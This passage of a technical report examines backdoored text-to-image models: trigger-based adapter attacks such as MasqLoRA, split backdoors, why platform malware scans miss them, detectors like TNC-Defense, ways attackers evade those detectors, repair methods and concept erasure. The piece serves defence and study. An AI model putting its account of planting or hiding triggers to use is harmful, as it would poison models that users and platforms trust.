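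Because users combine adapters, the team also loaded up to four backdoored ones together on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Adapters loaded | Object swap: success | Object swap: CLIP score | Unsafe style: success | Unsafe style: CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 31.2 | 81.4% | 30.6 |
| 2 | 96.8% | 31.1 | 77.2% | 27.3 |
| 3 | 94.5% | 30.8 | 68.7% | 25.9 |
| 4 | 91.6% | 27.3 | 65.5% | 23.4 |

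The CLIP scores measure how well pictures match ordinary prompts. With four style adapters combined, the backdoors still worked about two times in three, but ordinary pictures matched their prompts much less well. That might be enough to make a user delete the adapters. However, clean style adapters can also interfere with each other, and the study includes no combination of clean adapters for comparison.

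Every adapter in the stack had a backdoor, so the test doesn't show how one backdoored adapter would behave among three clean ones, which is more likely on a real user's computer. Lyu and colleagues also report no tests at reduced adapter strength, although many users lower the strength to blend adapters.

### Comparing "car" with "cool car"

The same step that makes MasqLoRA work also leaves a trace. An adjective such as "cool" normally changes the meaning of "car" only slightly, so the two encodings remain similar. MasqLoRA has to pull them apart. Lyu and colleagues propose an audit that measures the similarity of many such pairs in the base model, measures it again with the adapter loaded, and looks for a sudden drop:

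$$\text{drop}(a,b) = \cos\big(E_{\text{base}}(a),\,E_{\text{base}}(b)\big) - \cos\big(E_{\text{adapted}}(a),\,E_{\text{adapted}}(b)\big)$$

Here $E$ is the text encoder, and $a$ and $b$ are the two phrases. If their similarity were 0.9 before loading the adapter and 0.3 afterwards, the drop would be 0.6. In the team's demonstration on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a clean adapter stayed close to the base model on every pair. With the backdoored adapter, similarity fell sharply at the trigger word in both the text encoder and the denoising network.

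Chen and Zhu's drift score needed a clean copy of the encoder, which limited its use for finding unknown backdoors. Someone auditing an adapter already has a clean copy, because unloading the adapter restores the base model. A user can also compare images generated with and without the adapter, using the same prompt and starting noise.

Lyu and colleagues give no timings, but the text-encoder half of the audit should be quick because it involves no image generation. Pairing 10,000 common adjectives with one core word gives about 10,000 short phrases to encode, which would probably take a few minutes at most on a graphics processor. Longer triggers would take far longer to search for, since two adjectives in a particular order give 100 million combinations from the same vocabulary. Style adapters are harder to audit than object adapters because they work with any subject, so the auditor has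 no single core word to start from.

The audit also assumes that attackers prefer common words to rare symbols. A search through common adjectives would miss the random strings that suit someone who wants secret access to forbidden images. A backdoor that changes only the denoising network would leave the text encodings unchanged, so the auditor would need the comparison inside that network, which takes more computation.

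The audit could also flag harmless adapters, since an adapter for a cartoon mascot called Cool Car should change what that phrase means. Lyu and colleagues proposed no cut-off, measured no false-alarm rate, and tested only their own attack. An attacker who knew about the audit could try to keep the drop small, though this might lower the attack's success rate.

Some backdoors don't work until the user combines two files. *Combinational Backdoor Attack Against Customized Text-to-Image Models* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2024) splits a backdoor between a text encoder and a denoising network. Either half produces normal pictures when its partner is clean, even if the prompt contains the trigger. The example victim is a developer who pairs an encoder tuned for anime with a denoising network that imitates the style of the image generator Midjourney.

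A platform that generates test images from each file separately would find nothing wrong with either half. Comparing encodings might still reveal an oddity in the text encoder, but not its purpose. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since 1,000 files form 499,500 pairs. Splitting the attack conceals it, but also means it reaches only people who happen to choose both halves.

### What Civitai and Hugging Face check

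Both platforms scan uploaded files for hostile code. The main worry is pickle, a format long used for model weights, because opening a pickle file can run a program on the user's computer. According to its *Malware Scanning* page, Hugging Face scans every file each time an uploader changes a model. It also lists the program components that each pickle file would load and highlights suspicious ones, but its *Pickle Scanning* page warns that this is "not 100% foolproof".

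Outside companies provide further scans. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog, a software security company, JFrog's scanner looks for malicious code inside model files. A second scanner, from Protect AI, catches exploits in pickle and other formats.

Civitai publishes a pickle-scan result and a virus-scan result for each file. The example file on its *Model versions* page passed both scans and uses safetensors, a format that stores weights without program code and so removes the danger of pickle. Arc en Ciel, a smaller host, says on its *Trust* page that it delivers model weights only in formats that can't carry such code.

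None of these code checks would stop MasqLoRA, because its backdoor consists of ordinary weights and can be in a file with no malicious code. A green mark beside a download means that opening the file probably won't harm the computer, but a user could easily think it also means the images will be safe.

Commercial tools may look for more than code. A 2024 scan report from the security company Palo Alto Networks has a heading for backdoor threats but doesn't explain what the scanner tests. The documentation from Civitai and Hugging Face doesn't describe any search for hidden image triggers.

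Both platforms also restrict content. Civitai banned depictions of self-harm in 2025, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported, and later that year it banned models of real people. Hugging Face forbids sexual material involving minors. It also requires uploaders to reduce the risk that others will use their models to make child abuse or pro-terror material, according to a summary in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*.

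Moderators can apply such rules most easily when a model's name, description or sample pictures reveal its purpose. Even then, enforcement is uneven. The research group AI Forensics found that seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt (Stan, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, July 2026). A backdoored oil-painting adapter would be much harder to catch, because its page could show only oil paintings.

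Removing a file from one site may not stop it from spreading. Civitai users began organising to save models when the site signalled policy changes under pressure from payment processors, and they stepped up the effort after it announced the ban on models of real people. They uploaded removed models to Hugging Face, and some shared software for moving files in batches. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes a chat channel with hundreds of members doing this. People who didn't know what a backdoored adapter contained could spread it in the same way after its removal.

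Checking a file's origin offers some protection. Uploaders to Hugging Face can sign their changes cryptographically, which proves who made them but not that the file is safe. On Civitai, anyone can look up a file's hash, a kind of checksum, to find the version it came from. Users can detect someone else's altered copy of a popular adapter by comparing its hash with the original's, but this doesn't help if the original uploader planted the backdoor. Neither platform's documentation describes a way to verify what training data an uploader used.

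### Evidence outside the laboratory

Lyu and colleagues, the platforms' own pages and the news reports about the platforms document no backdoored image adapter in circulation. JFrog flagged around 100 worrying models on Hugging Face, but *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes the danger as hostile code. About a fifth could open a connection that might let an attacker control the user's computer remotely, and security researchers may have uploaded some of them as tests. The image models in the AI Forensics and 404 Media investigations made harmful pictures openly.

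The platforms' scans were unlikely to find a backdoored adapter because they examine code, not the images a prompt produces. A victim's complaint could reveal one, but only if someone then compared images made with and without the adapter and found the trigger phrase.

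## TNC-Defense: spotting and repairing a backdoored model

An auditor can check a suspicious adapter by unloading it and comparing the model's images with and without it. But a company that has fine-tuned a downloaded model on its own pictures has no clean version to go back to. A customer's complaint may raise suspicion, but nobody at the company will know the trigger or the target. An outside auditor usually can't inspect the weights, because the company treats them as a trade secret.

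*Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces TNC-Defense, a method for this situation. The auditor, perhaps a government agency or a platform that offers many companies' models, looks for signs of a backdoor in records of how the model generates each image. The company then uses the auditor's findings to repair the model instead of discarding it.

A backdoor stays inactive unless a prompt contains its trigger, so running a large batch of test prompts wouldn't be enough to find it. TNC-Defense and its main predecessors therefore examine prompts as users send them, and can find a backdoor only after somebody has activated it.

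### What earlier detectors look for

*T2IShield* (2024) describes a detector that examines each word's cross-attention map. In a prompt for a dog on a beach, "dog" and "beach" normally have different maps. A trigger that replaces the whole picture tends to dominate the maps of all the other words, so they look alike. One of the detector's two tests puts a threshold on a single number that summarizes how much the maps differ, and the other compares how the maps vary together. In the paper's own experiments, the detector had an F1 score of 88.9%, a measure that combines the share of triggered prompts caught with the share of alarms that were correct.

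UFID needs only finished images. It adds random phrases to the prompt, typically generates four pictures, and measures how similar they are. The added phrases should change the picture when the prompt is ordinary, but when a trigger dominates the prompt, the model keeps producing nearly the same picture.

Both methods rely on the trigger controlling the whole picture. *Fine-grained Prompt Screening* (2025) shows why they struggle with EvilEdit, which replaces a single object. In one example, a triggered prompt produced a zebra instead of a cat, but the animal was still walking among people, as the prompt described. In such cases, the attention maps stay distinct and added phrases still affect the scene. Jiang and colleagues found that T2IShield and UFID also did poorly against backdoors that change only the style, though both were very effective when the target was a complete image.

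GrainPS, the method proposed in *Fine-grained Prompt Screening*, pairs each object word in the prompt with each of the other words, such as "cat" with "beautiful". It then compares what the cross-attention layers compute for the pair with what they compute for the object word alone. An ordinary adjective changes the result only slightly, so a word that repeatedly changes it a lot is probably the trigger. The audit that Lyu and colleagues proposed for adapters makes a similar comparison, but GrainPS takes its words from the user's prompt, so it doesn't have to guess the trigger.

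NaviT2I hides parts of the prompt in turn and measures how much the network's neuron activity changes in the first denoising step, because hiding a trigger tends to cause an unusually large change. Stopping after one step makes the method fast, but it can miss a backdoor that takes effect later. T2IShield, GrainPS and NaviT2I all need access to the model's internals, which the auditor in Wang and colleagues' scenario doesn't have.

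### Rewording every prompt

A service can sometimes disable a trigger without detecting it. In *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2024) altered each prompt slightly before it reached the text encoder. Their program replaced look-alike characters with Latin ones, swapped some words for synonyms or translations, and added small spelling mistakes. One backdoored model produced a dog when the prompt "beautiful car" contained a look-alike character, but a car when the same prompt used only Latin letters.

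Without the defence, all six tested triggers worked at least 99% of the time. Rewording reduced the success rate to 0% for Rickrolling the Artist and for a personalisation attack called Textual Inversion. VillanDiffusion still worked in 28% to 30% of attempts.

The defence rewords the prompt, which works because many attacks change the meaning of one exact phrase. After the Textual Inversion attack, the encoding of "beautiful car" had moved close to that of the target dog breed, but the encoding of "beautiful automobile" had not. VillanDiffusion does not change the text encoder, but rewording still stops its trigger from dominating the attention maps.

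How well this defence works depends partly on how the prompt is reworded. Lin and colleagues tested it in their BackdoorDM benchmark using only synonyms, which helped against Textual Inversion and EvilEdit but failed against Rickrolling the Artist and BadT2I. Those two attacks can use an odd or invisible character as the trigger, and replacing the words around it probably leaves it in place.

Rewording is also unlikely to stop a trigger that works in many wordings, such as the cat prompt that produced hateful memes. And because the service rewords every prompt, any side effects can reach every user. FID improved in all of Chew and colleagues' tests, but they measured it on captions for pictures of faces. An average like that wouldn't show whether a synonym had spoiled a detail that one user cared about.

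### Disagreement between neighbouring steps

TNC stands for temporal noise consistency. The partly denoised image changes only a little from one step to the next, so the model's successive noise predictions should be similar. Wang and colleagues found that a trigger makes the model depart from its normal denoising path at certain steps, where successive predictions suddenly differ.

For a prompt $c$, the method measures the disagreement at step $t$ as the average squared difference between two neighbouring predictions:

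$$\text{TNC}_t(c) = \text{MSE}\big(\hat{\epsilon}_t(c),\,\hat{\epsilon}_{t-1}(c)\big)$$

Predictions disagree somewhat even for clean prompts, and more at some steps than at others. The company therefore supplies 500 clean prompts, and the auditor calculates the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of their disagreement at each step. A new prompt raises an alarm if, at any monitored step, its own disagreement exceeds

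$$\tau_t = \mu_t + k_t\,\sigma_t$$

The multiplier $k_t$ ranges from 2.5 to 6. It is lowest at the step where clean prompts vary most and highest where they vary least:

$$k_t = 2.5 + 3.5\times\frac{\sigma_{\max}-\sigma_t}{\sigma_{\max}-\sigma_{\min}}$$

Some invented numbers show how this works.

| Point in generation | $\mu_t$ | $\sigma_t$ | $k_t$ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.020 | 0.004 | 2.5 | 0.030 |
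| Middle | 0.010 | 0.002 | 4.8 | 0.020 |
| Late | 0.006 | 0.001 | 6.0 | 0.012 |

A disagreement of 0.025 would pass at the early step but raise an alarm at the middle one.

A single fixed multiplier is a problem because the method checks many steps and raises an alarm if any one value is too high. With 50 denoising steps, it monitors roughly the first 30. If the values followed a bell curve and the steps were independent, a limit of three standard deviations would wrongly flag about 4% of clean prompts, and a limit of 2.5 would flag about 17%. Raising the limit to six at every step would nearly eliminate false alarms, but the method would then miss weaker disturbances in the early steps, when many backdoors take effect.

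The auditor needs the model's noise predictions but not its weights, which Wang and colleagues call "gray-box" access. They expect a contract to require the company to share logs of these predictions. A company might still refuse, since a competitor could use the logs to imitate its model. The researchers suggest sending encrypted logs to a secure processor that releases only the result and then deletes the logs, but they didn't build or test this. It would protect the company's secrets but wouldn't prove that the logs were genuine.

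The logs also have to match the service's settings. Users can often change the strength of classifier-free guidance, which alters the predictions. When the auditor's baseline used a guidance strength of 7.5 and the user chose another, detection became much worse. Using a separate baseline for each setting restored detection.

### How well it detects triggers

Wang and colleagues compared the detectors on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with five kinds of backdoor. Each test set contained 500 prompts with the trigger and 500 without, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.5. T2IShield appears twice because it has two detection tests.

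| Backdoor | T2IShield, threshold | T2IShield, covariance | UFID | NaviT2I | TNC-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, invisible character | 0.516 | 0.509 | 0.509 | 0.914 | 0.938 |
| BadT2I, sentence | 0.496 | 0.511 | 0.589 | 0.745 | 0.912 |
| EvilEdit | 0.510 | 0.491 | 0.542 | 0.634 | 0.744 |
| VillanDiffusion | 0.637 | 0.724 | 0.919 | 0.939 | 0.962 |
| Personalisation | 0.531 | 0.591 | 0.667 | 0.527 | 0.749 |
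| Average | 0.538 | 0.565 | 0.645 | 0.751 | 0.861 |

TNC-Defense did best on every backdoor. NaviT2I came close on two of them but was little better than guessing on the personalisation attack, which disturbs the predictions mainly in the middle of generation or later. T2IShield's averages are far below its published score, probably because four of these five backdoors leave much of the picture unchanged.

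An accuracy of about 0.75 on the two hardest attacks is still poor. Accuracy combines missed triggers with false alarms, so it doesn't show how many of each occurred. For instance, if the method wrongly flagged 5% of clean prompts, an accuracy of 0.744 on EvilEdit would mean it caught only about 54% of triggered ones.

Newer models were harder to check. Average accuracy fell to 0.785 on SDXL, and was 0.664 for EvilEdit. Stable Diffusion 3 predicts noise differently, so the team measured changes in the half-finished picture instead. They tested only BadT2I on that model and reached 0.767 for the character trigger and 0.854 for the sentence trigger. NaviT2I scored about 0.51 on both.

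None of the backdoors produced unsafe images. BadT2I stamped a patch on the picture, VillanDiffusion returned a picture of a hacker, and the other two turned a dog into a zebra or a toy dog. The method doesn't classify what a picture shows, so a violent scene that replaced the whole image might be as easy to detect as the hacker picture. A backdoor that kept the user's scene and only removed a person's clothes would be more like turning a dog into a zebra, where the method did worst.

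Detection adds little computation because the service produces the noise predictions anyway. Wang and colleagues report that it took 8.3 denoising steps on average, compared with 50 for T2IShield and 200 for UFID, which generates four pictures. The 8.3 average presumably covers only flagged prompts, since the method can't clear a prompt until it has checked every monitored step.

### Retraining the affected steps

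Most repairs before TNC-Defense depended on knowing the trigger. Wang and colleagues describe two of them, SAU and SKD-CAG, which make a model unlearn the trigger. SAU compares attention patterns with and without the trigger. SKD-CAG uses the backdoored model as its own teacher, training it to respond to the triggered prompt as it does to the clean one.

TNC-Defense needs one prompt that actually activated the backdoor, but the company doesn't have to work out which part is the trigger. A language model writes 100 longer versions of the prompt that keep the original wording and add scenery or objects. The backdoored model and a separate reference model then each generate an image for every version. The company must first check a few of the reference model's images to make sure the prompt doesn't activate a backdoor in that model too.

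The repair continues training on these pairs of pictures, making this loss as small as possible:

$$L = \big\lVert \hat{\epsilon}_\theta(x^{\text{ref}}_t,t,c)-\epsilon\big\rVert^2 + 0.1\,\cos\!\big(\hat{\epsilon}_\theta(x^{\text{ref}}_t,t,c),\;\hat{\epsilon}_\theta(x^{\text{bad}}_t,t,c)\big)$$

$x^{\text{ref}}_t$ and $x^{\text{bad}}_t$ are noisy versions of the reference and backdoored pictures. The first term is ordinary training, which teaches the model to pair the triggered prompt with a normal picture, much like the fine-tuning that removed BadT2I. The second term makes the predictions for the two pictures point in different directions, which disrupts generation of the attacker's target.

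Training covers only the part of generation where the detector found a problem. That was the first 20% for the two BadT2I backdoors and the first 60%, the whole monitored period, for EvilEdit and personalisation. The repair took about three minutes on one high-end GPU.

The next table gives the attack success rate (as a fraction) and the FID on ordinary prompts, before and after repair. Wang and colleagues didn't include VillanDiffusion in this test.

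| Backdoor | Success before | Success after | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, invisible character | 1.000 | 0.000 | 39.27 | 43.52 |
| BadT2I, sentence | 1.000 | 0.000 | 41.19 | 46.62 |
| EvilEdit | 0.468 | 0.040 | 36.28 | 44.36 |
| Personalisation | 0.929 | 0.020 | 54.80 | 35.11 |
| Average | 0.849 | 0.015 | 42.89 | 42.40 |

After the repair, FID on ordinary pictures got worse for three of the four models, but a large improvement on the personalised model makes the average look as if the repair did no harm. That improvement is ambiguous, because FID here measures how closely a model's pictures resemble those of a clean reference model. The repair used pictures from clean Stable Diffusion 1.4 as training data, so it may only have made the personalised model more like the standard one, which a company that wants to keep its own style might not consider an improvement.

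A small test of style is more reassuring. After repair, a BadT2I model drew recognisable Van Gogh pictures 91% of the time, down from 94%, and the results for Picasso and Japanese woodblock prints fell by two or three percentage points. But the reference model also knows these styles, so the test doesn't show whether a company's private style would survive the repair.

The second loss term and the targeting of specific steps both contributed to the repair. With only the first loss term, the average attack success rate was still 0.392 after repair. With both terms but training spread over all the steps, it was 0.297. Longer training over all the steps matched the targeted repair's success rate for the BadT2I sentence trigger, but FID rose to 50.62, compared with 46.62 for the targeted repair.

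An older alternative, UCE, edits the cross-attention layers so that the suspected trigger means nothing. It cut EvilEdit's success rate to 0.006 but raised FID on ordinary prompts from 36 to 112. The trigger in the EvilEdit test was "beautiful dog", and removing that phrase's meaning doesn't restore the model's ability to draw a dog from it, whereas a reference picture shows what the model should draw. Lin and colleagues found the same problem with T2IShield's repair, which reduced accuracy on ordinary prompts to zero for backdoors that swap objects.

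On SDXL, the repair reduced attack success rates to between 0% and 5.5%, and FID rose for all four models. On a repaired Stable Diffusion 1.4, repeating the BadT2I trigger five times in one prompt reactivated the backdoor in about 0.1% of attempts. These tests cover only the trigger in the detected prompt, so they don't show whether a repair based on a single prompt removes any other backdoors in the model.

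### One real alarm in 550

Half the prompts in the detection tests contained a trigger, but on a real service almost none would. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 contains it, and that a detector catches 90% of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The probability that an alarm is real is then

$$\frac{0.9\times 0.0001}{0.9\times 0.0001+0.05\times 0.9999}\approx 0.0018$$

or about one in 550. A service that handles ten million prompts a day would get about 900 real alarms and 500,000 false ones. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

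The assumed 5% false-alarm rate is at the low end of what Chen and colleagues measured. When they tested a semantic backdoor, whose trigger is a meaning instead of a fixed phrase, they also ran four detection tests on a clean model, and the tests wrongly flagged between 5% and 19% of prompts.

Blocking every flagged prompt would therefore annoy many users for each harmful picture it stopped. The detector is more useful to an auditor who only wants to know whether the model has a backdoor, because the auditor can study the alarms together. False alarms should be scattered over unrelated prompts, while real ones share the trigger. In the example above, the detector would flag 900 of the day's 1,000 prompts with the trigger. For most other words, it would flag about 5% of the prompts containing them, so a phrase with a rate of 90% would stand out. This wouldn't work as well for EvilEdit, where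 the detection rate is lower, or for a trigger without fixed wording.

The company needs only one correctly flagged prompt to repair the model. To find one, it can run the flagged prompts through the reference model and look for pairs of pictures that differ suspiciously. If it acts on a false alarm, it retrains the model on another model's pictures without removing the backdoor.

### Attacks that evade the detectors

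Wang and colleagues tried to defeat their own detector in two ways. First, they trained a backdoored model with an added penalty for disagreement between neighbouring steps. This made detection worse, but it also degraded the pictures, with or without the trigger, so users would have less reason to adopt the model. Second, they trained the backdoor only on the later steps, which the detector doesn't monitor. The BadT2I patch never appeared, probably because the main content of a picture is settled earlier. A backdoor that altered only fine detail might still work in those later steps.

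Attackers have had more success against the older detectors. The table shows the share of prompts each detector flagged in Chen and colleagues' tests. The first column gives each detector's false alarm rate on a clean model.

| Detector | Clean model | VillanDiffusion | EvilEdit | Semantic backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaviT2I | 10% | 99% | 22% | 12% |
| UFID | 19% | 86% | 37% | 20% |
| T2IShield, threshold | 11% | 97% | 35% | 26% |
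| T2IShield, covariance | 5% | 69% | 11% | 2% |

NaviT2I and UFID flagged the semantic backdoor barely more often than they flagged a clean model, so an alarm from either would be almost no evidence of a backdoor. T2IShield's threshold test did slightly better, but it still failed because the target contained several related subjects, which spread the trigger's influence over the attention maps. When Chen and colleagues used a target with a single subject, T2IShield's two tests caught 98% to 100% of triggered prompts.

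The semantic backdoor paper did not test TNC-Defense. The backdoor would probably be hard to detect, because it alters the cross-attention weights, as EvilEdit does, and EvilEdit was the hardest backdoor for TNC-Defense to detect.

The same detector can also get very different results in different studies. Chen and colleagues found that NaviT2I flagged every triggered prompt from a personalisation attack, but Wang and colleagues measured its accuracy on such an attack at only 0.527. The two teams may have used different forms of personalisation, which can affect different parts of the model.

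The shared benchmark BackdoorDM covers only four defences: Elijah, TERD, T2IShield and rewording with synonyms. TERD detected all the backdoors with triggers in the starting noise. For triggers in the prompt, Lin and colleagues found no defence that worked consistently across the attacks. The benchmark doesn't include UFID, NaviT2I or TNC-Defense, so the evidence that TNC-Defense is better than its rivals comes from its own inventors. Two other papers propose detectors. The one in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026) requires full access to the model, so an outside auditor couldn't use it. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) tests its detector against MasqLoRA, which Wang and colleagues did not do.

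A detector can also check whether the picture matches the prompt, without using the image generator's internal signals. *BlackMirror* (2026) uses a model that interprets both images and text to find mismatches, such as a zebra in place of the requested dog. It then varies the prompt and checks whether the same mismatch appears again. This should reduce false alarms, because ordinary drawing mistakes are less likely to recur. It was more reliable than earlier image-only methods at finding backdoors that change an object, a patch or a style. An auditor could use it without logs from the company, but its accuracy depends on how well the second model interprets the picture.

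## Erased Stable Diffusion: fine-tuning a model away from unsafe images

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) fine-tunes a trained model to remove a concept it learned from its training pictures, such as how to draw nudity, whereas the repair in TNC-Defense removes a rule that an attacker added. ESD needs no pictures, only the name of the concept. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method, and many later ones build on it.

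### Why developers change the weights

The obvious alternative is to filter the training data and retrain the model. The makers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 did this, using 150,000 hours of GPU time, and some users thought the pictures got worse. The filtering was also incomplete. Gandikota and colleagues generated an image for each of the 4,703 prompts in I2P, the collection of real users' prompts that researchers also use to test filters. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796 images with exposed body parts, and version 2.0 still produced 417.

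Safety filters and steering cost much less, but people who run an open model themselves can remove them, so ESD changes the weights instead.

### Learning from a frozen copy

ESD starts with two copies of the model. One stays frozen and acts as the teacher, and training changes the other. At each training step, the changing copy starts from pure noise with the prompt "nudity" and stops partway, which leaves a half-finished picture. The frozen copy then predicts the noise in that picture twice, once with the prompt and once without. The difference between the two predictions is what the concept contributes, and ESD trains the new model to move the opposite way:

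$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\;\leftarrow\;\epsilon^*(x_t,t,\varnothing)-\eta\,\big[\epsilon^*(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon^*(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

Here $\epsilon^*$ is the frozen model's prediction, $c$ is the concept, $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt and $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. Suppose the frozen model predicts 0.2 for one number in the picture with the empty prompt and 0.6 with the concept as the prompt. The concept adds 0.4, so with $\eta = 1$ the training target is 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2.

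Classifier-free guidance amplifies the change during image generation. At a guidance strength of 7.5, the original model's prediction in this example would be 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.4 = 3.2. The erased model's prediction would be 0.2 − 7.5 × 0.4 = −2.8 if its unprompted prediction stayed at 0.2.

The formula follows from a statement about probabilities. ESD aims for a model that makes an image $x$ less likely the more strongly the original model associates it with the concept:

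$$P_\theta(x)\;\propto\;\frac{P^*(x)}{P^*(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

Up to a scaling factor, a noise prediction describes how to change a noisy picture to make it more probable. Bayes' rule turns $\log P^*(c\mid x)$ into $\log P^*(x\mid c)-\log P^*(x)$ plus a constant. The network's predictions with and without the prompt correspond to those two terms, and substituting them gives the training target.

Gandikota and colleagues train different weights for different concepts. To erase an artist's style, they change only the cross-attention layers (ESD-x), so the erasure takes effect mainly when the prompt names the artist. Nudity can appear even when the user didn't ask for it, so to erase it they train all of the denoising network except the cross-attention layers (ESD-u). After 1,000 training steps at $\eta = 1$, the I2P total fell from 796 to 134.

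A higher $\eta$ erases more but does more damage. The last column shows how much less often a classifier recognised ordinary objects, such as a petrol pump or a golf ball, in the erased model's pictures.

| $\eta$ | Training target in the example | Nudity erased | Loss of accuracy on ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.2 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | −1.0 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | −3.8 | 92% | 34% |

Going from 1 to 10 removes about half of the remaining nudity but makes the damage nearly five times as large, which is a bad trade-off for most uses.

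### Other ways to erase a concept

UCE (unified concept editing) needs no training steps. It uses the same kind of arithmetic as EvilEdit, the backdoor that rewrites cross-attention weights in a second. EvilEdit makes a trigger mean the attacker's target, whereas UCE makes "nudity" mean nothing. It looks for a new table of weights $W'$ that satisfies

$$W'c_{\text{nudity}}\approx W\,c_{\text{blank}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad W'c_{\text{keep}}\approx W\,c_{\text{keep}}$$

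for every concept on a list that the developer wants to keep. The whole edit takes about 30 seconds.

MACE (mass concept erasure) is designed to remove up to 100 concepts at once. Because the text encoder encodes each word in context, the words around "nude" in a prompt also carry some of its meaning. MACE first edits cross-attention to remove that meaning from the neighbouring words. Then it trains a LoRA adapter for each concept to suppress attention in the area where the concept appears, using pictures in which another program has marked that area. Finally, it merges the adapters with a formula that limits interference between them.

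Specially constructed prompts can still bring an erased concept back in many of these models. Three methods therefore search for leftover routes to the concept and close them. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, start with a UCE edit. Their method, RECE, then calculates which encoding $c'$ has the same effect on the edited model as "nudity", encoded as $c$, had on the original:

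$$\min_{c'}\;\sum_i\big\lVert W_i^{\text{new}}c'-W_i^{\text{old}}c\big\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert c'\rVert^2$$

The sum runs over the key and value tables in all the cross-attention layers. RECE erases the encoding it finds and repeats the search, three times for nudity. The second term keeps $c'$ small, because erasing an unrestricted $c'$ badly damaged unrelated pictures.

*Receler* (2023) leaves the original weights alone and adds a small module after each cross-attention layer. It alternates between training these modules on ESD's target and searching for encodings that still produce the concept. AdvUnlearn also combines ESD's target with such a search, but changes the text encoder. Buster, a safeguard built on a backdoor technique, changes the text encoder too. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that an edited encoder can protect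 other image models that use the same encoder.

All these methods need a word for what they remove, but developers can train on images instead. SafeGen uses sets of pictures to teach the model to turn nude images into corrupted ones, and changes layers that process the picture but not the prompt. Preference-based methods train the model to favour safe pictures over unsafe ones. Both approaches depend on which harmful pictures the training covered, not on how a user words a request. In *ForceForget*, Han and Li (2026) found that SafeGen only halved the number of exposed body parts on I2P, from 810 to 405.

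### Counting what is left

*Erased but Not Forgotten* (Braun, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies backdoors that survive erasure, but it also compares six erasure methods on models without backdoors. It ran the models on the 931 I2P prompts labelled sexual and used a detector called NudeNet to count exposed body parts in the images. The paper gives no count for the unaltered model on these prompts, so readers can use its figures to rank the methods but not to tell how much each one removed.

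Three tests on all 4,703 prompts do include the original model. Gong and colleagues used the same detector threshold as Braun and colleagues, as did Han and Li. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) used a stricter threshold and counted fewer kinds of body part.

| Method | 931 sexual prompts | All prompts, Gong | All prompts, Han and Li | All prompts, stricter test |
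|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | not given | 646 | 810 | 209 |
| ESD | 197 | 121 | 133 | 80 |
| UCE | 83 | 186 | – | 71 |
| RECE | 52 | 66 | 92 | 68 |
| MACE | 45 | – | 117 | 74 |
| RECELER | 34 | – | – | – |
| AdvUnlearn | 18 | – | – | 35 |

AdvUnlearn did best in both tests that included it. The order of UCE, RECE and MACE is less certain, because MACE beat RECE in the first column and lost to it in the other two.

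The count of 197 for ESD looks too high. It comes from only 931 of the 4,703 prompts, yet two other teams counted just 121 and 133 on the full set. Braun and colleagues trained ESD for this test at half its original learning rate, which probably weakened it. ESD may therefore be closer to the other methods than it appears in the first column.

These numbers are totals of NudeNet detections, not shares of images. One image can contain several detections, as *SHIFT* (2026) specifies for its own results. In *Selective Amnesia* (2023), NudeNet detected 1,013 armpits in 1,000 Stable Diffusion 1.4 images of a naked person. Armpits, bellies and feet make up 342 of the 646 detections that Gong and colleagues found in the original model's images. Without them, the count falls from 304 for the original model to 33 for ESD, a drop of 89%, compared with 81% with them included.

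The detector also makes mistakes. *Selective Amnesia* describes six images that NudeNet flagged for genitals they didn't show. Kim, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation*, therefore relied mainly on ImageGuard, a model that interprets the whole picture. ImageGuard found nudity in 51% of the original model's images and 8% of ESD's, while NudeNet found it in 30% and 3%, so ESD removed most of the nudity by either measure.

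Most of the evidence concerns nudity, and erasing nudity does less to reduce other harmful content. Erasing it with ESD lowered the share of images flagged as inappropriate on I2P's violence prompts only from 43% to 37%. When Gandikota and colleagues instead erased a long list of unsafe terms, the share fell to 24%. Han and Li trained their own method on both nudity and violence, and reduced the share from 34% to 12% on violence prompts and from 33% to 10% on hate prompts. Both teams used versions of the Q16 classifier, which misses many hateful pictures, so the figure for hate may be too favourable.

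### What else disappears

Average quality scores barely reflect the damage that erasure does. On ordinary photo captions, ESD's FID at $\eta = 1$ was 13.68, slightly better than the original model's 14.50. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that the reference photographs contain no nudity, so a model that generates less of it produces images closer to them.

The damage is easier to see when the model is tested on particular objects. The same team erased ten kinds of object, one at a time, and used a classifier to identify the objects in the generated images. On average, accuracy fell from 78% to 13% on the erased object, but it also fell from 78% to 63% on the other nine. Erasing the French horn harmed the other objects most, reducing their accuracy from 76% to 49%. Churches were the hardest to erase. Their accuracy fell only from 74% to 54%, because the model sometimes removed the crosses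 and left the building.

People are another sensitive subject. Braun and colleagues erased either one or five celebrities from a model, then prompted it for images of ten other celebrities and measured how often a face classifier recognised those ten.

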